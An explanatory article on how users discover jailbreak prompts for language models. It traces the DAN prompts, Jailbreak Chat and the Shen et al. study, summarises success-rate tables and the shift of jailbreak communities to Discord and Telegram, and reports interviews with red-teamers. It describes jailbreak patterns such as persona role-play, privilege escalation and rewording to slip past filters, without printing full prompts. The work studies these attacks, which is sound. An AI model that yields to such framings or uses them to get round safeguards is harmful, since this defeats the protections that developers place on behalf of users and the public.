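# How users discover prompts that alter language-model behaviour through context alone

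## What a prompt can change in a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and the companies behind them train and configure the models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with weapons or malware. Since late 2022, people who can change only what they type have kept finding prompts that make the models answer anyway. The first widely shared examples were the "Do Anything Now" prompts, which ChatGPT users began to pass around at that time. How much a prompt can change depends on how the model turns text into more text.

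### Weights and context

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program around it picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. Each probability has the form

P(next token | context; weights)

where the bar means "given".

A language model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes them as the connection strengths between the nodes of a neural network, which the training algorithm adjusts when the model makes mistakes. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion weights. A model's weights stay fixed while people use it. The context is all the text the model reads before it produces the next token: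 the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents or examples, and the part of the answer already written.

A user controls only the context, and usually only part of it, because the developer writes the opening. But every probability the model computes depends on the context. With the same weights, a model is likely to produce a sonnet after one context and a refusal after another. A user can type a new context in a minute, whereas developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

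### Where default behaviour comes from

Default behaviour is what a deployed model does when the context gives it no special reason to do otherwise. Developers produce it in stages.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model practises predicting the next token, and GPT-3 did this over 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). The result is a base model, which continues text in the direction it seems to be going. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may add more questions, because the web also contains lists of questions. It does not consistently help users or refuse requests.

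In post-training, developers train the model further on examples and judgements of good answers, so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. This changes the model's weights, and the changes persist across conversations. The probability of each response still depends on the context, so the opening words of a refusal become very likely after text that resembles the restricted requests in the model's training.

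The system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places at the start of the context, usually hidden from the user. It might set a tone, name the product or forbid a subject. Model developers train models to give these instructions priority over the user's, but the model still reads the system prompt and the user's messages as one sequence of text.

Many companies now add classifiers, separate models that read inputs or outputs and block those they classify as forbidden. In June 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, released one underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with safeguards lifted in some areas. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flags a request,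 an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reports that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Two people can therefore ask the same question of products built on the same model and be treated differently because of software outside the model.

A prompt can change which of a model's trained tendencies prevails in a conversation, though it cannot undo pretraining or post-training. A model that almost always refuses one wording of a request may be much less likely to refuse another. The prompt can also compete with the system prompt for influence, since both are part of the context. A classifier is harder to influence because it isn't trained to follow the user's instructions. The user has to write something it misjudges, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this happens. To make such errors rarer, the company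 sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless and allow only those that look very clearly safe.

### Learning from the context

Instructions or examples in a language model's context can change what the model does without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, if the context consists of the lines "bread = pain", "milk = lait" and "apple =", the model is very likely to continue with "pomme", even though the context contains no instruction to translate. Without the first two lines, the model could continue with a recipe or a share price.

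Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, were the first to show at scale that context alone can change a language model's behaviour. They tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen collections of language tasks. The model got only a plain-language instruction in the "zero-shot" condition, an instruction and one worked example in the "one-shot" condition, and as many examples as would fit in its 2,048-token context, typically 10 to 100, in the "few-shot" condition. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% respectively. The few-shot score matched or beat those of the best models trained specially for the task and tested under the same rules. Larger models generally gained more from examples than smaller ones did. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tasks even with examples, including tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

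Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. For translation, the second explanation is hard to reject, because two word pairs are too few to teach French. The examples determined which of its existing abilities GPT-3 used. Prompts that get around a restriction are limited in the same way, since they can draw only on what the model learned in training and what the user typed in. A model that never learned some piece of chemistry will not reliably produce it, however the prompt is worded.

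Instructions work in the same way as examples. If a user asks for every answer in the style of a ship's log, the model will write both weather forecasts and recipes in that style. It returns to its default behaviour in a new conversation with an empty context.

How reliably a model follows such instructions depends on its training. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same sensitive questions, along with a request not to apologise or mention being an AI model. The March version complied in 74% of cases and the June version in 19%. Since the prompts were the same, the difference came from changes OpenAI had made.

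Prompts can now be much longer than GPT-3 allowed. Claude Fable 5 accepts up to 1 million tokens, according to *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That is nearly 500 times GPT-3's limit.

### Jailbreaks and their neighbours

A jailbreak is text in the context that gets a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. It doesn't have to look technical. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, jailbreaking has become more difficult, but users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it suspects no provider can currently prevent all jailbreaks.

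People define jailbreaks differently. When a researcher published answers he had obtained from Fable 5 that month, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because he had got past the model's conversational refusals but not the independent classifiers that guard against the most serious risks. The distinction is useful because the two barriers fail separately. Elsewhere, though, Anthropic uses a broader definition. It describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, and it counts safety training among those safeguards, along with classifiers, access controls and monitoring. By that definition, talking a model out of a trained refusal is a jailbreak, though it may be a minor one.

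Jailbreaks also differ in reach. Some unlock a single behaviour for a single request. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most requests in a restricted area, though each study sets its own threshold for "most". FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI security, counts an attack as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as biology or cybersecurity (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Anthropic uses the word for a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours, without specifying a percentage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, rates scope from zero to three. Its top rating requires a jailbreak to work across at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack with no specific redesign (Tom's Hardware, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, 2026). A finding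 of "no universal jailbreak" therefore means little unless the reader knows which threshold was used.

Prompt injection exploits the same weakness as jailbreaking, but the attacker places the instructions in material that the model processes for someone else. For example, a job applicant might add an instruction to recommend the candidate to a CV, in white text on a white background, which the employer's model then reads. The employer is the victim and has typed nothing unusual, unlike a jailbreaker, who works against the developer's restrictions. The attack is possible because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens, with no reliable mark to separate them. Some writers also speak of "direct" prompt injection when a user's own message overrides a system prompt, which overlaps with jailbreaking.

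Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on new examples, and the new behaviour then appears in every conversation without any special prompt. It requires access to the weights or to a provider's training service, so a person who only has a chat window cannot do it. Brown and colleagues report that fine-tuning usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for a task, compared with the few dozen that fit in GPT-3's context. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose developer has published the weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the safeguards on such models are easier to remove.

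The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of restricted requests that a model answers when someone uses the jailbreak. Kumari's *Explained* (2026), in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, reports that classifiers cut this rate from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's own tests on 10,000 jailbreak prompts. The rate depends on how many attempts the tester allows. If an attack works once in ten tries and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 tries is 1 − 0.9^15, or about 79%. The security company Gray Swan measures how often prompt injection succeeds at least once within 15 attacks. Its results, given in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026), range from 2.3% for the most resistant model to 94.3% for the least resistant. These percentages would all be lower for a single attack, so they can't be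 compared directly with Anthropic's.

### Why the same prompt works on Monday and fails on Tuesday

Chance is one reason, because the program draws each token from probabilities the model supplies. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. The program divides each token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. If two candidate tokens have chances of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, the more likely one rises to 94% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 67% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most likely token. Each token drawn joins the context for all later ones, so a different first word can change the whole answer from a refusal to compliance.

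*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a model refuses a prompt on one run and answers it on another. The experiment ran the same prompts through several models under five random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random draws. At temperature 1.0, between 12% and 24% of the prompts, depending on the model, got a refusal under one seed and an answer under another. Even at temperature 0, where the output should not vary, 5% to 12% flipped. Some of these flips probably come from rounding differences in the graphics processors that run the models. Others come from errors by the automated judge that sorted answers from refusals. For one model, Qwen 2.5, the judge accounted for at least 9 of 81 flips. The models consistently refused most prompts. The prompts that flipped were near the borderline between refusal and answer, where someone adjusting a jailbreak word by word is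 likely to be working.

The other reason is that the provider may have changed something. Chen and colleagues took the jailbreak with the most votes in a public collection, a role-play text, and applied it unchanged to 100 sensitive questions. They labelled every response by hand.

| Model version | Answered when asked plainly | Answered with the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 21% | 78% |
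| GPT-4, June 2023 | 5% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 8% | 96% |

Between March and June, the prompt's success rate fell from 78% to 31% on GPT-4 but barely changed on GPT-3.5, which answered the plain questions slightly more often than before. Random sampling is unlikely to explain the drop on GPT-4. The team ran the models at a temperature of 0.1, and when they gave the same version of GPT-3.5 an opinion survey twice, its answers differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of answers changed. Chen and colleagues suspected that the June update gave GPT-4 a stronger safety layer, but they could not confirm this from outside.

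A provider can move a model name to a newer version without notice, so users may not know which version they are testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

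The provider doesn't have to change the model's weights either. It can rewrite the system prompt in an afternoon or retrain a classifier. Anthropic retrained a classifier in June 2026 after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company says the new classifier stops that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than the old one did.

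When a prompt that worked yesterday fails today, the user can't easily tell whether someone has fixed the behaviour or the failure is due to chance. Three failures in a row are weak evidence of a fix, since a prompt that succeeds 30% of the time will fail three times running in about one case out of three. Telling the two apart takes many repetitions of the same prompt, preferably compared against a version of the model known to be unchanged, but users of a chat website seldom have access to such a version.

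## The "Do Anything Now" prompts of 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, users of the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT were posting prompts that made it break its rules, many of which asked for an "evil" version of the chatbot. According to Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture, forum users found on 15 December that they could get around the restrictions using a character named DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". The first DAN prompt came from a user called walkerspider, a college student studying electrical engineering, who told Business Insider that it took him about an hour.

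The prompt asked ChatGPT to pretend to be another AI that did not have to follow OpenAI's rules, and the user then put questions to that character. Walker, as the press called him, wanted the character to be neutral, and he thought OpenAI's restrictions also blocked material they should have allowed. Many users already gave the model roles for fun. A press account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, traces his inspiration to a Reddit forum where users had ChatGPT play other parts, such as a computer terminal or a spiteful teenage girl with opinions on Israel and the Palestinians. If a few sentences could change the model's tone that much, they might also change what it refused to do.

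Other users began revising the prompt within a day. A user called AfSchool posted version 2.0 on 16 December to fix problems with the original, according to Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, and more revisions followed as people noticed that particular words made a difference. The prompt had reached version 6.0 by 7 February 2023, the games site Kotaku reported. By then it included a game in which the character started with 35 points, lost four whenever it broke character and "died" when it ran out. Users called the points tokens, though they were unrelated to the tokens in which a model processes text. Successive versions changed the number of points, the size of the penalty and the list of rules the character was supposed to ignore.

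*See How Reddit Users Have Unlocked the Dark Side of ChatGPT* (Dirks, 2023) reports that the post introducing the points suggested they scared DAN into obeying. This was one user's impression, and a handful of tries is weak evidence when outputs are randomly sampled. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* explains the prompt mainly as role play, in which the user gave ChatGPT a character whose rules differed from OpenAI's. The points may have had no effect. CNBC reporters got DAN to write a violent haiku, but the prompt worked only sporadically, and forum members kept adjusting it.

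### Jailbreak Chat and OpenAI's response

In early 2023 Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, opened a website called Jailbreak Chat. *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) describes how Albert gathered prompts from Reddit and other forums, added some of his own, and let visitors try them, submit more, and vote each up or down according to how well it worked. The votes gave newcomers a rough guide to which prompts were worth copying, but they were poor measurements, since each voter might have tried a prompt once, on a different question from the last voter and perhaps on a different version of the model.

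People used the prompts for different purposes. Albert got ChatGPT to give directions for building weapons. He also used jailbreaks for imitations of Ernest Hemingway, which ChatGPT would write without them, because he thought the results were better. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used one to get a prediction for a college basketball tournament. The model picked Gonzaga University, which lost. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society compared the jailbreakers to the phone phreaks, who began manipulating the telephone network in the 1950s to explore it.

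OpenAI's public attitude was fairly relaxed. A spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did, but would warn, suspend or ban users who persistently sent prompts that violated its policies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that the company was considering a bounty programme, which would pay people for reporting weaknesses, or a network of "red teamers", people who attack a system to find its faults. He called "democratized red teaming" one reason for deploying the models. OpenAI also said that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had stronger restrictions than its predecessors. A role-play prompt from Jailbreak Chat that had worked on the original ChatGPT worked only occasionally on GPT-4.

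*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) classified 78 prompts from Albert's site, the best-known jailbreak site, covering every suitable prompt published there between 11 February and 27 April 2023. Three of the researchers sorted the prompts independently, then met to settle their differences, and ended with ten patterns in three broad types. "Pretending" prompts change the setting of the conversation but still ask the forbidden question, for instance inside a game. "Attention shifting" prompts turn the request into another task, such as continuing a story. "Privilege escalation" prompts tell the model that its restrictions have been lifted. Four months after DAN, pretending still appeared in 97% of the prompts, while privilege escalation appeared in 18% and attention shifting in 6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because many prompts combined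 types.

Liu and colleagues then wrote five questions for each of eight kinds of use that OpenAI prohibited. They tried all 40 questions with each of the 78 prompts, five times each on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and judged the results by hand. The experiment took 31,200 queries and cost $402.21. Their main success figure is 86.3%, though their summary does not make clear what it is a percentage of. It is probably the share of the 3,120 prompt-question pairs that succeeded, since 86.3% of 40 questions or of 78 prompts is not a whole number. The prompts succeeded less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, and those that combined privilege escalation with other techniques succeeded most often. The figure is a poor guide to how often a typical jailbreak attempt of the time succeeded, because the prompts came from a site where users had already submitted what seemed to work.

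### Collecting a year of prompts

In *Do Anything Now*, the largest study of the early prompts, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They presented the work at CCS, a computer security conference, in 2024. The prompts came from 14 sources, made up of three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three websites and two existing datasets. Of these, 1,405 prompts, or about one in eleven, were jailbreaks. Websites supplied 509 of them, Discord 469, Reddit 425 and the datasets two.

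The researchers mostly relied on the labels of the people sharing prompts to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. They counted prompts as jailbreaks if, for example, the post was tagged "Jailbreak" or appeared on r/ChatGPTJailbreak, and two of the researchers reviewed what the software had extracted. Three people then separately classified a random sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts. They agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.925 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The collection is therefore a fairly reliable record of what people shared as jailbreaks, whether or not the prompts worked.

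The collection leaves out small private groups because the team considered only the 20 largest Discord servers that matched the search term "ChatGPT", and kept those with channels for collecting prompts. It also misses the earliest DAN prompts. Its first DAN-type prompt dates from 8 January 2023, more than three weeks after the date Know Your Meme gives, and its prompts from r/ChatGPT start only in February.

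Shen and colleagues counted 803 accounts that had shared at least one jailbreak. Of those, 632 (79%) did so only once. Another 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, with an average of nine prompts each. These 28 made up 3.5% of the accounts but contributed about 250 prompts, roughly 18% of the collection. The most active was a Discord account that posted 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days in 2023, joined in discussions of strategy, and quickly adapted its prompts from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. The share of people who contributed only once may be lower than 79%, because someone who posted once on Reddit and once on Discord appears as two one-time contributors.

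The one-time contributors did not guarantee that their prompts worked, and commenters often discussed whether they did. Many prompts grew long as people added to them. Jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times as many as ordinary prompts, and the average peaked in June, September and November 2023, months in which OpenAI released updates to ChatGPT. Users seem to have responded to new restrictions by writing longer prompts, without good evidence that this helped. When the team tested 55 of the prompts, it found only a weak link between length and success (a rank correlation of 0.156), which could easily be due to chance.

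### Variation and selection

Shen and colleagues traced how the prompts were related by comparing the wording of all 1,405 jailbreaks in pairs. They used the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another (one for "cat" and "cart"). They converted the distances into similarity scores, linked every two prompts that scored above 0.5, and ran an algorithm that identifies groups with many internal links and few links to other groups, which produced 131 groups. The paper calls them "communities", but "prompt clusters" is less misleading, because the groups consist of texts with similar wording, and two people who had never been in contact could have posted prompts in the same one.

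The cluster around the original DAN spread most widely. Its prompts assign the model the DAN character and repeat that the rules do not apply to it. A second cluster, which appeared in February 2023, adds claims of special access and demands that the model always give an answer. Its prompts average 934 tokens, more than twice the DAN cluster's 426. Other clusters place the request in a fictional world or set up two characters who contradict each other. One cluster requires swearing in every sentence. More than 22% of the answers to its prompts were toxic by an automatic measure, compared with 0.01% for the DAN cluster, so the wording of a jailbreak affected how the model answered as well as whether it answered.

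These clusters developed through a process like variation and selection in biology. Users copied a prompt and changed it, sometimes on purpose and sometimes because they had a slightly different idea of what made it work. They tried the new version, criticized or praised it in the comments, and passed on what seemed to work. The prompts could improve without anyone understanding the model. About 91% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters lasted 42 days and involved two accounts posting in two places, while the large clusters lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts posting in seven places. Shen and colleagues suggest that effectiveness explains the difference, because people share and adapt prompts that work, while the rest soon vanish.

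The lifetimes alone don't establish this, because a large cluster tends to span more time than a small one anyway. Two prompts that appear at random moments in a year are four months apart on average, while the first and last of 25 are about eleven months apart. Some of the difference between 42 and 208 days must come from this effect. The collection also stopped in December 2023, when several of the large clusters were still active.

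The success rates are better evidence for selection. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the 55 tested prompts from the 11 largest clusters succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, compared with 64.4% for 129 prompts drawn at random from the smaller clusters. The difference was larger in the share of prompts that succeeded more than 80% of the time, which was two-thirds for the large clusters and 39% for the small ones. Users did tend to spread the more effective prompts, but they selected loosely. Sixteen of the 129 prompts from smaller clusters worked more than 95% of the time, yet few people had adopted them. The 55 prompts come in families of five that share much of their wording, so they are closer to 11 independent cases than to 55.

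Prompts generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. Websites then became the main channel, carrying more than 75% of new jailbreaks from September 2023. Many of these were on FlowGPT, where users could publish a prompt packaged with a model as a ready-made service. Two of the large clusters that emerged after May 2023 appeared nowhere else. Shen and colleagues reported this to FlowGPT, whose security team began an investigation.

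Some Discord users tried to slow the spread. One cluster took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the comments, its users asked each other not to post the prompts in public, to avoid detection. Fewer people would test and improve a prompt that stayed on one server, but secrecy may still have been worthwhile, because a company can't easily block a text it has never seen. Eight of the 16 most effective obscure prompts came from Discord, six from websites and two from Reddit.

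### Testing the prompts on six models

Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write 30 questions for each of 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, from malware and fraud to legal opinions and political lobbying, and reviewed the questions by hand. They then took five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. They tested every prompt with every question five times, for a total of 107,250 samples (13 × 30 × 11 × 5 × 5). An attempt counted as a success only if the model answered the question. For example, a general description of botnets did not count as an answer to a question about building one.

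The team ran this test on six models and also asked each one the questions without a jailbreak. This baseline is essential because if a model answers a question when asked plainly, there is no restriction for the jailbreak to remove.

| Model | Success without a jailbreak | Average of the 55 jailbreaks | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
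| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM (ZhipuAI) | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The baselines are high because OpenAI's policy prohibited many uses that the models had received little training to refuse. Without a jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the questions about political lobbying and 80% of those asking for financial advice, but only 5.3% of those about illegal activity. The average jailbreak raised the rate for illegal activity to 51.7%, and the best one raised it to 100%. For lobbying, the average jailbreak lowered the rate to 89.6%, partly because the model kept to its assigned character and declined tasks that did not suit the role. An average over all 13 areas therefore understates the prompts' effect in areas where the model usually refused.

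Dolly had received no training from human ratings of its answers, the main method OpenAI used to teach its models to refuse. It answered most questions without a jailbreak, and adding one made almost no difference, as one would expect if jailbreaks work mainly by removing refusals. On PaLM 2, the average jailbreak barely raised the success rate above the baseline, though the best one reached 91%. People had written most of these prompts for ChatGPT (on FlowGPT, 90% of the jailbreaks named GPT-3.5 as their target), and many lost their effect on another company's model, while a few still worked well. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days.

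All six of these models are long obsolete, and the percentages say nothing about how present models respond to the same texts.

### The update of November 2023

Since OpenAI kept dated versions of GPT-3.5 available, Shen and colleagues could repeat the test as the model changed.

| GPT-3.5 version | Without a jailbreak | Large clusters, average | Large clusters, best | Small clusters, average | Small clusters, best |
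|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The prompts' effectiveness changed little in June, as Chen and colleagues also found for GPT-3.5. In November, 39 of the 55 prompts from the large clusters now succeeded less than 10% of the time, including those that had been the most effective before.

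However, the baseline did not change. The November version answered 41.6% of the restricted questions when asked directly, about four times the success rate of the average jailbreak. The team also attached the failed prompts to harmless questions, such as the sum of one and one, and the model refused those as well. It was evidently responding mainly to the text of the jailbreak, and little to the request that followed. Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably added a safeguard against known jailbreaks without announcing it. They could not confirm this from outside, and retraining on examples of such prompts might produce the same pattern.

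The smaller clusters support the idea that the defence depended on familiar wording. Their prompts had worked slightly less well than the famous ones before November, but worked slightly better afterwards. Three of them, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still worked more than 80% of the time. Users who wanted a prompt to keep working therefore had a reason not to share it widely.

The team also tested whether rewording the prompts weakened the defence, as it should if the defence recognised wording. Altering 1% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 51.7%, while altering 5% raised it to 77.8% and 10% to 85.7%. Automatic paraphrasing had a similar effect. The average prompt recovered less, from 10.3% to between 27% and 39% depending on the method, well short of the 68.5% it had reached in March. A typical prompt needed fewer than ten rewordings to do better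 than the original, and the strongest needed four or fewer. The update therefore blocked more than exact copies of old prompts, but people could still get through by making small changes and trying again, as DAN's users had done since its second day.

Separate filters helped only a little on average. Shen and colleagues placed three of them around the March version of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's own moderation tool, which checks a model's answers, lowered the average success rate by 9.1 percentage points, and the other two lowered it by 3.0 and 1.9. Against the most effective jailbreak, OpenAI's tool lowered the success rate by 43 points. Filtering prompts by their meaning would also have been difficult, because most jailbreaks closely resembled the innocent role-playing prompts that people write for games and stories.

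The team reported its findings to OpenAI, ZhipuAI, Databricks, LMSYS and FlowGPT. Only LMSYS had acknowledged the report by the time the team submitted its paper. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, published in August 2026, says that outsiders still often have no way to tell a developer about a jailbreak, and that most existing channels require overly broad confidentiality agreements.

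### From r/ChatGPTJailbreak to Discord and Telegram

Jailbreak Chat stopped updating after May 2023, and the original DAN cluster died out that October, but people continued to share jailbreaks. By 2026 they were using different platforms for different purposes, according to research by the threat intelligence group Open Measures, which IT Brew summarises in *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. People come across jailbreaking methods on the anonymous forum 4chan, develop them together on Discord, and sell them on Telegram. They use X, formerly Twitter, to promote them and direct users to the Discord servers. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the report, described jailbreaking as a former niche interest that now has its own division of labour.

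Part of this was already visible in 2023, when people used Discord for long-running private work and the websites had begun to offer jailbreaks as a service. The open trade on Telegram is less certain, because Open Measures studies cybercrime and its account combines people who sell stolen data with people who share prompts. Aliapoulios called his view of X more a subjective interpretation than a result from data. Bitsight, a security company that sells products in this area, describes a similar move from prompts that anyone could copy and paste to private channels and specialised tools. Public material is still of some use, though. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that some jailbreaks that worked in its 2026 tests used building blocks from open forums and code repositories.

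On 18 December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, its best-known forum for jailbreak prompts, without warning, as PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that day. The forum then had more than 229,000 members, up from some 13,500 when Shen and colleagues collected its prompts. Reddit replaced it with a notice that cited only a violation of Rule 8, which prohibits interfering with the normal use of Reddit. Some users guessed that jailbreak prompts threatened Reddit's agreements to supply data to AI companies, but nothing in the notice supports this.

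Another possible reason for the ban emerged a few days later. WIRED's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* describes a discussion on the same forum in which a user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini instead. Someone supplied the fake image. Reddit removed both posts after WIRED alerted it to them, and a spokesperson pointed to the site's rule against intimate images made without consent. The forum's ban, however, cited a different rule, which WIRED calls the "don't break the site" rule. It is unclear whether the images had anything to do with the ban.

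In the same weeks, X was changing its terms of service to forbid jailbreaking and prompt injection meant to override safety controls. From 15 January 2026, users who broke the rule could lose their accounts. PiunikaWeb saw signs of a coordinated effort by the large platforms, but it offered no evidence that Reddit and X had consulted each other. Many of the forum's users moved to Discord, and some took their prompts to decentralised platforms, where no single company can delete them. Shen and colleagues had collected 225 of their 1,405 jailbreaks from r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which they could read without an invitation. Anyone repeating their study now would have to find those conversations on invitation-only servers, where some users were already asking each other to keep quiet in 2023.

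## How experts and novices look for a working prompt

The forum collections record which prompts people shared, but little about what those people tried first or why they thought a change had worked. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) put such questions to 28 people who deliberately made language models misbehave. They held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, when ChatGPT was weeks old. They began with the most active participants in public discussions on Twitter, Discord and Slack, then asked each interviewee whom else to talk to. The group included employees of Microsoft and Google, a penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems), an artist, a game designer and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight listed a PhD as their highest education, and two listed high school.

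Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, a method from sociology that suits activities nobody has yet described. The researcher builds an account of the activity from what participants say, rather than testing a hypothesis. The team first applied 265 labels to more than 2,000 passages in the transcripts of about 27 hours of recordings. Next they grouped the labels into 16 categories and looked for connections between them, such as what leads people to start and what they do as a result. Finally they chose one central category and arranged the others around it. Interviewing and analysis overlap in this method. After the first interview, for example, the team began asking people to share their screens and attack a model live, because concrete examples made for better conversations. Researchers stop recruiting when new interviews no longer change the categories, which happened here by the 28th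 interview.

Inie and colleagues mostly avoid counts because grounded theory can establish that people work in a certain way, but not how many do. They use "most" for more than 14 of the 28 and "some" for four to six.

Participants had no agreed name for what they were doing. Six called it prompt engineering, four red teaming and two jailbreaking, while others suggested scrying or spellcasting. Inie and colleagues settled on "LLM red teaming" and gave it five traits:

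- It is limit-seeking, because people try to make the model do what its creators do not want.
- It is non-malicious.
- It is manual, meaning that people write the prompts themselves.
- It is a team effort, in which people build on each other's published prompts.
- It requires an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to work without knowing why anything works.

The choice of interviewees partly explains the first four. The researchers excluded participants' ordinary uses of the models, leaving the limit-seeking ones. They were interested in handwritten prompts and recruited people who published their results and knew one another. They concede that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal, and their definition of red teaming excludes people who keep their methods secret. The alchemist mindset is more informative because nothing in the recruitment required it, and because several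 participants were professional machine-learning researchers, who might have been expected to have a theory.

### Spells, walls and landscapes

One participant explained that the vocabulary of magic, in which prompts are spells and models are demons, came from group chats on Twitter and from an older joke that machine learning is closer to alchemy than to science. He described the work as mixing things without knowing what they do, "throwing stuff at a wall, seeing what sticks". He didn't like the word "toolbox", because people know what a tool is for, and said he had a "pile of powders and potions" with unknown contents. Another participant compared the work to hacking at something with a machete. The paper's title comes from the same vocabulary of magic. To "summon" is to write the opening text that sets a scene or a task, after which the user tries to make the model do something particular.

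The first of these participants thought that talking about magic kept people honest, because it discouraged them from believing their own hype about the models. He had a point. The later theory that DAN obeyed for fear of losing points claimed more than a few tries could support, and a person who says "it's magic" at least avoids that mistake.

Inie and colleagues also collected the metaphors that participants used in passing. The most common was of the model as a fortress, with walls to get around, a guard to bypass and back doors to find. The next most common was of the model as an object to push in a direction or force into a corner. One participant spoke of a landscape, an image from the mathematics of training, in which a searcher climbs in small steps and can get stuck on a minor peak when a higher one exists elsewhere.

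The fortress and landscape pictures suggest different ways of searching. With a fortress, a prompt either gets in or doesn't, and a failed attempt reveals little about how close it came, so it makes sense to try very different prompts. On a landscape, similar prompts give similar results, so it is better to keep adjusting a prompt that nearly works, and to start somewhere else once the adjustments stop helping. Real systems resemble both. A classifier that blocks an answer outright is fairly like a wall, while trained refusals are more like a landscape, since small changes of wording can make them more or less likely.

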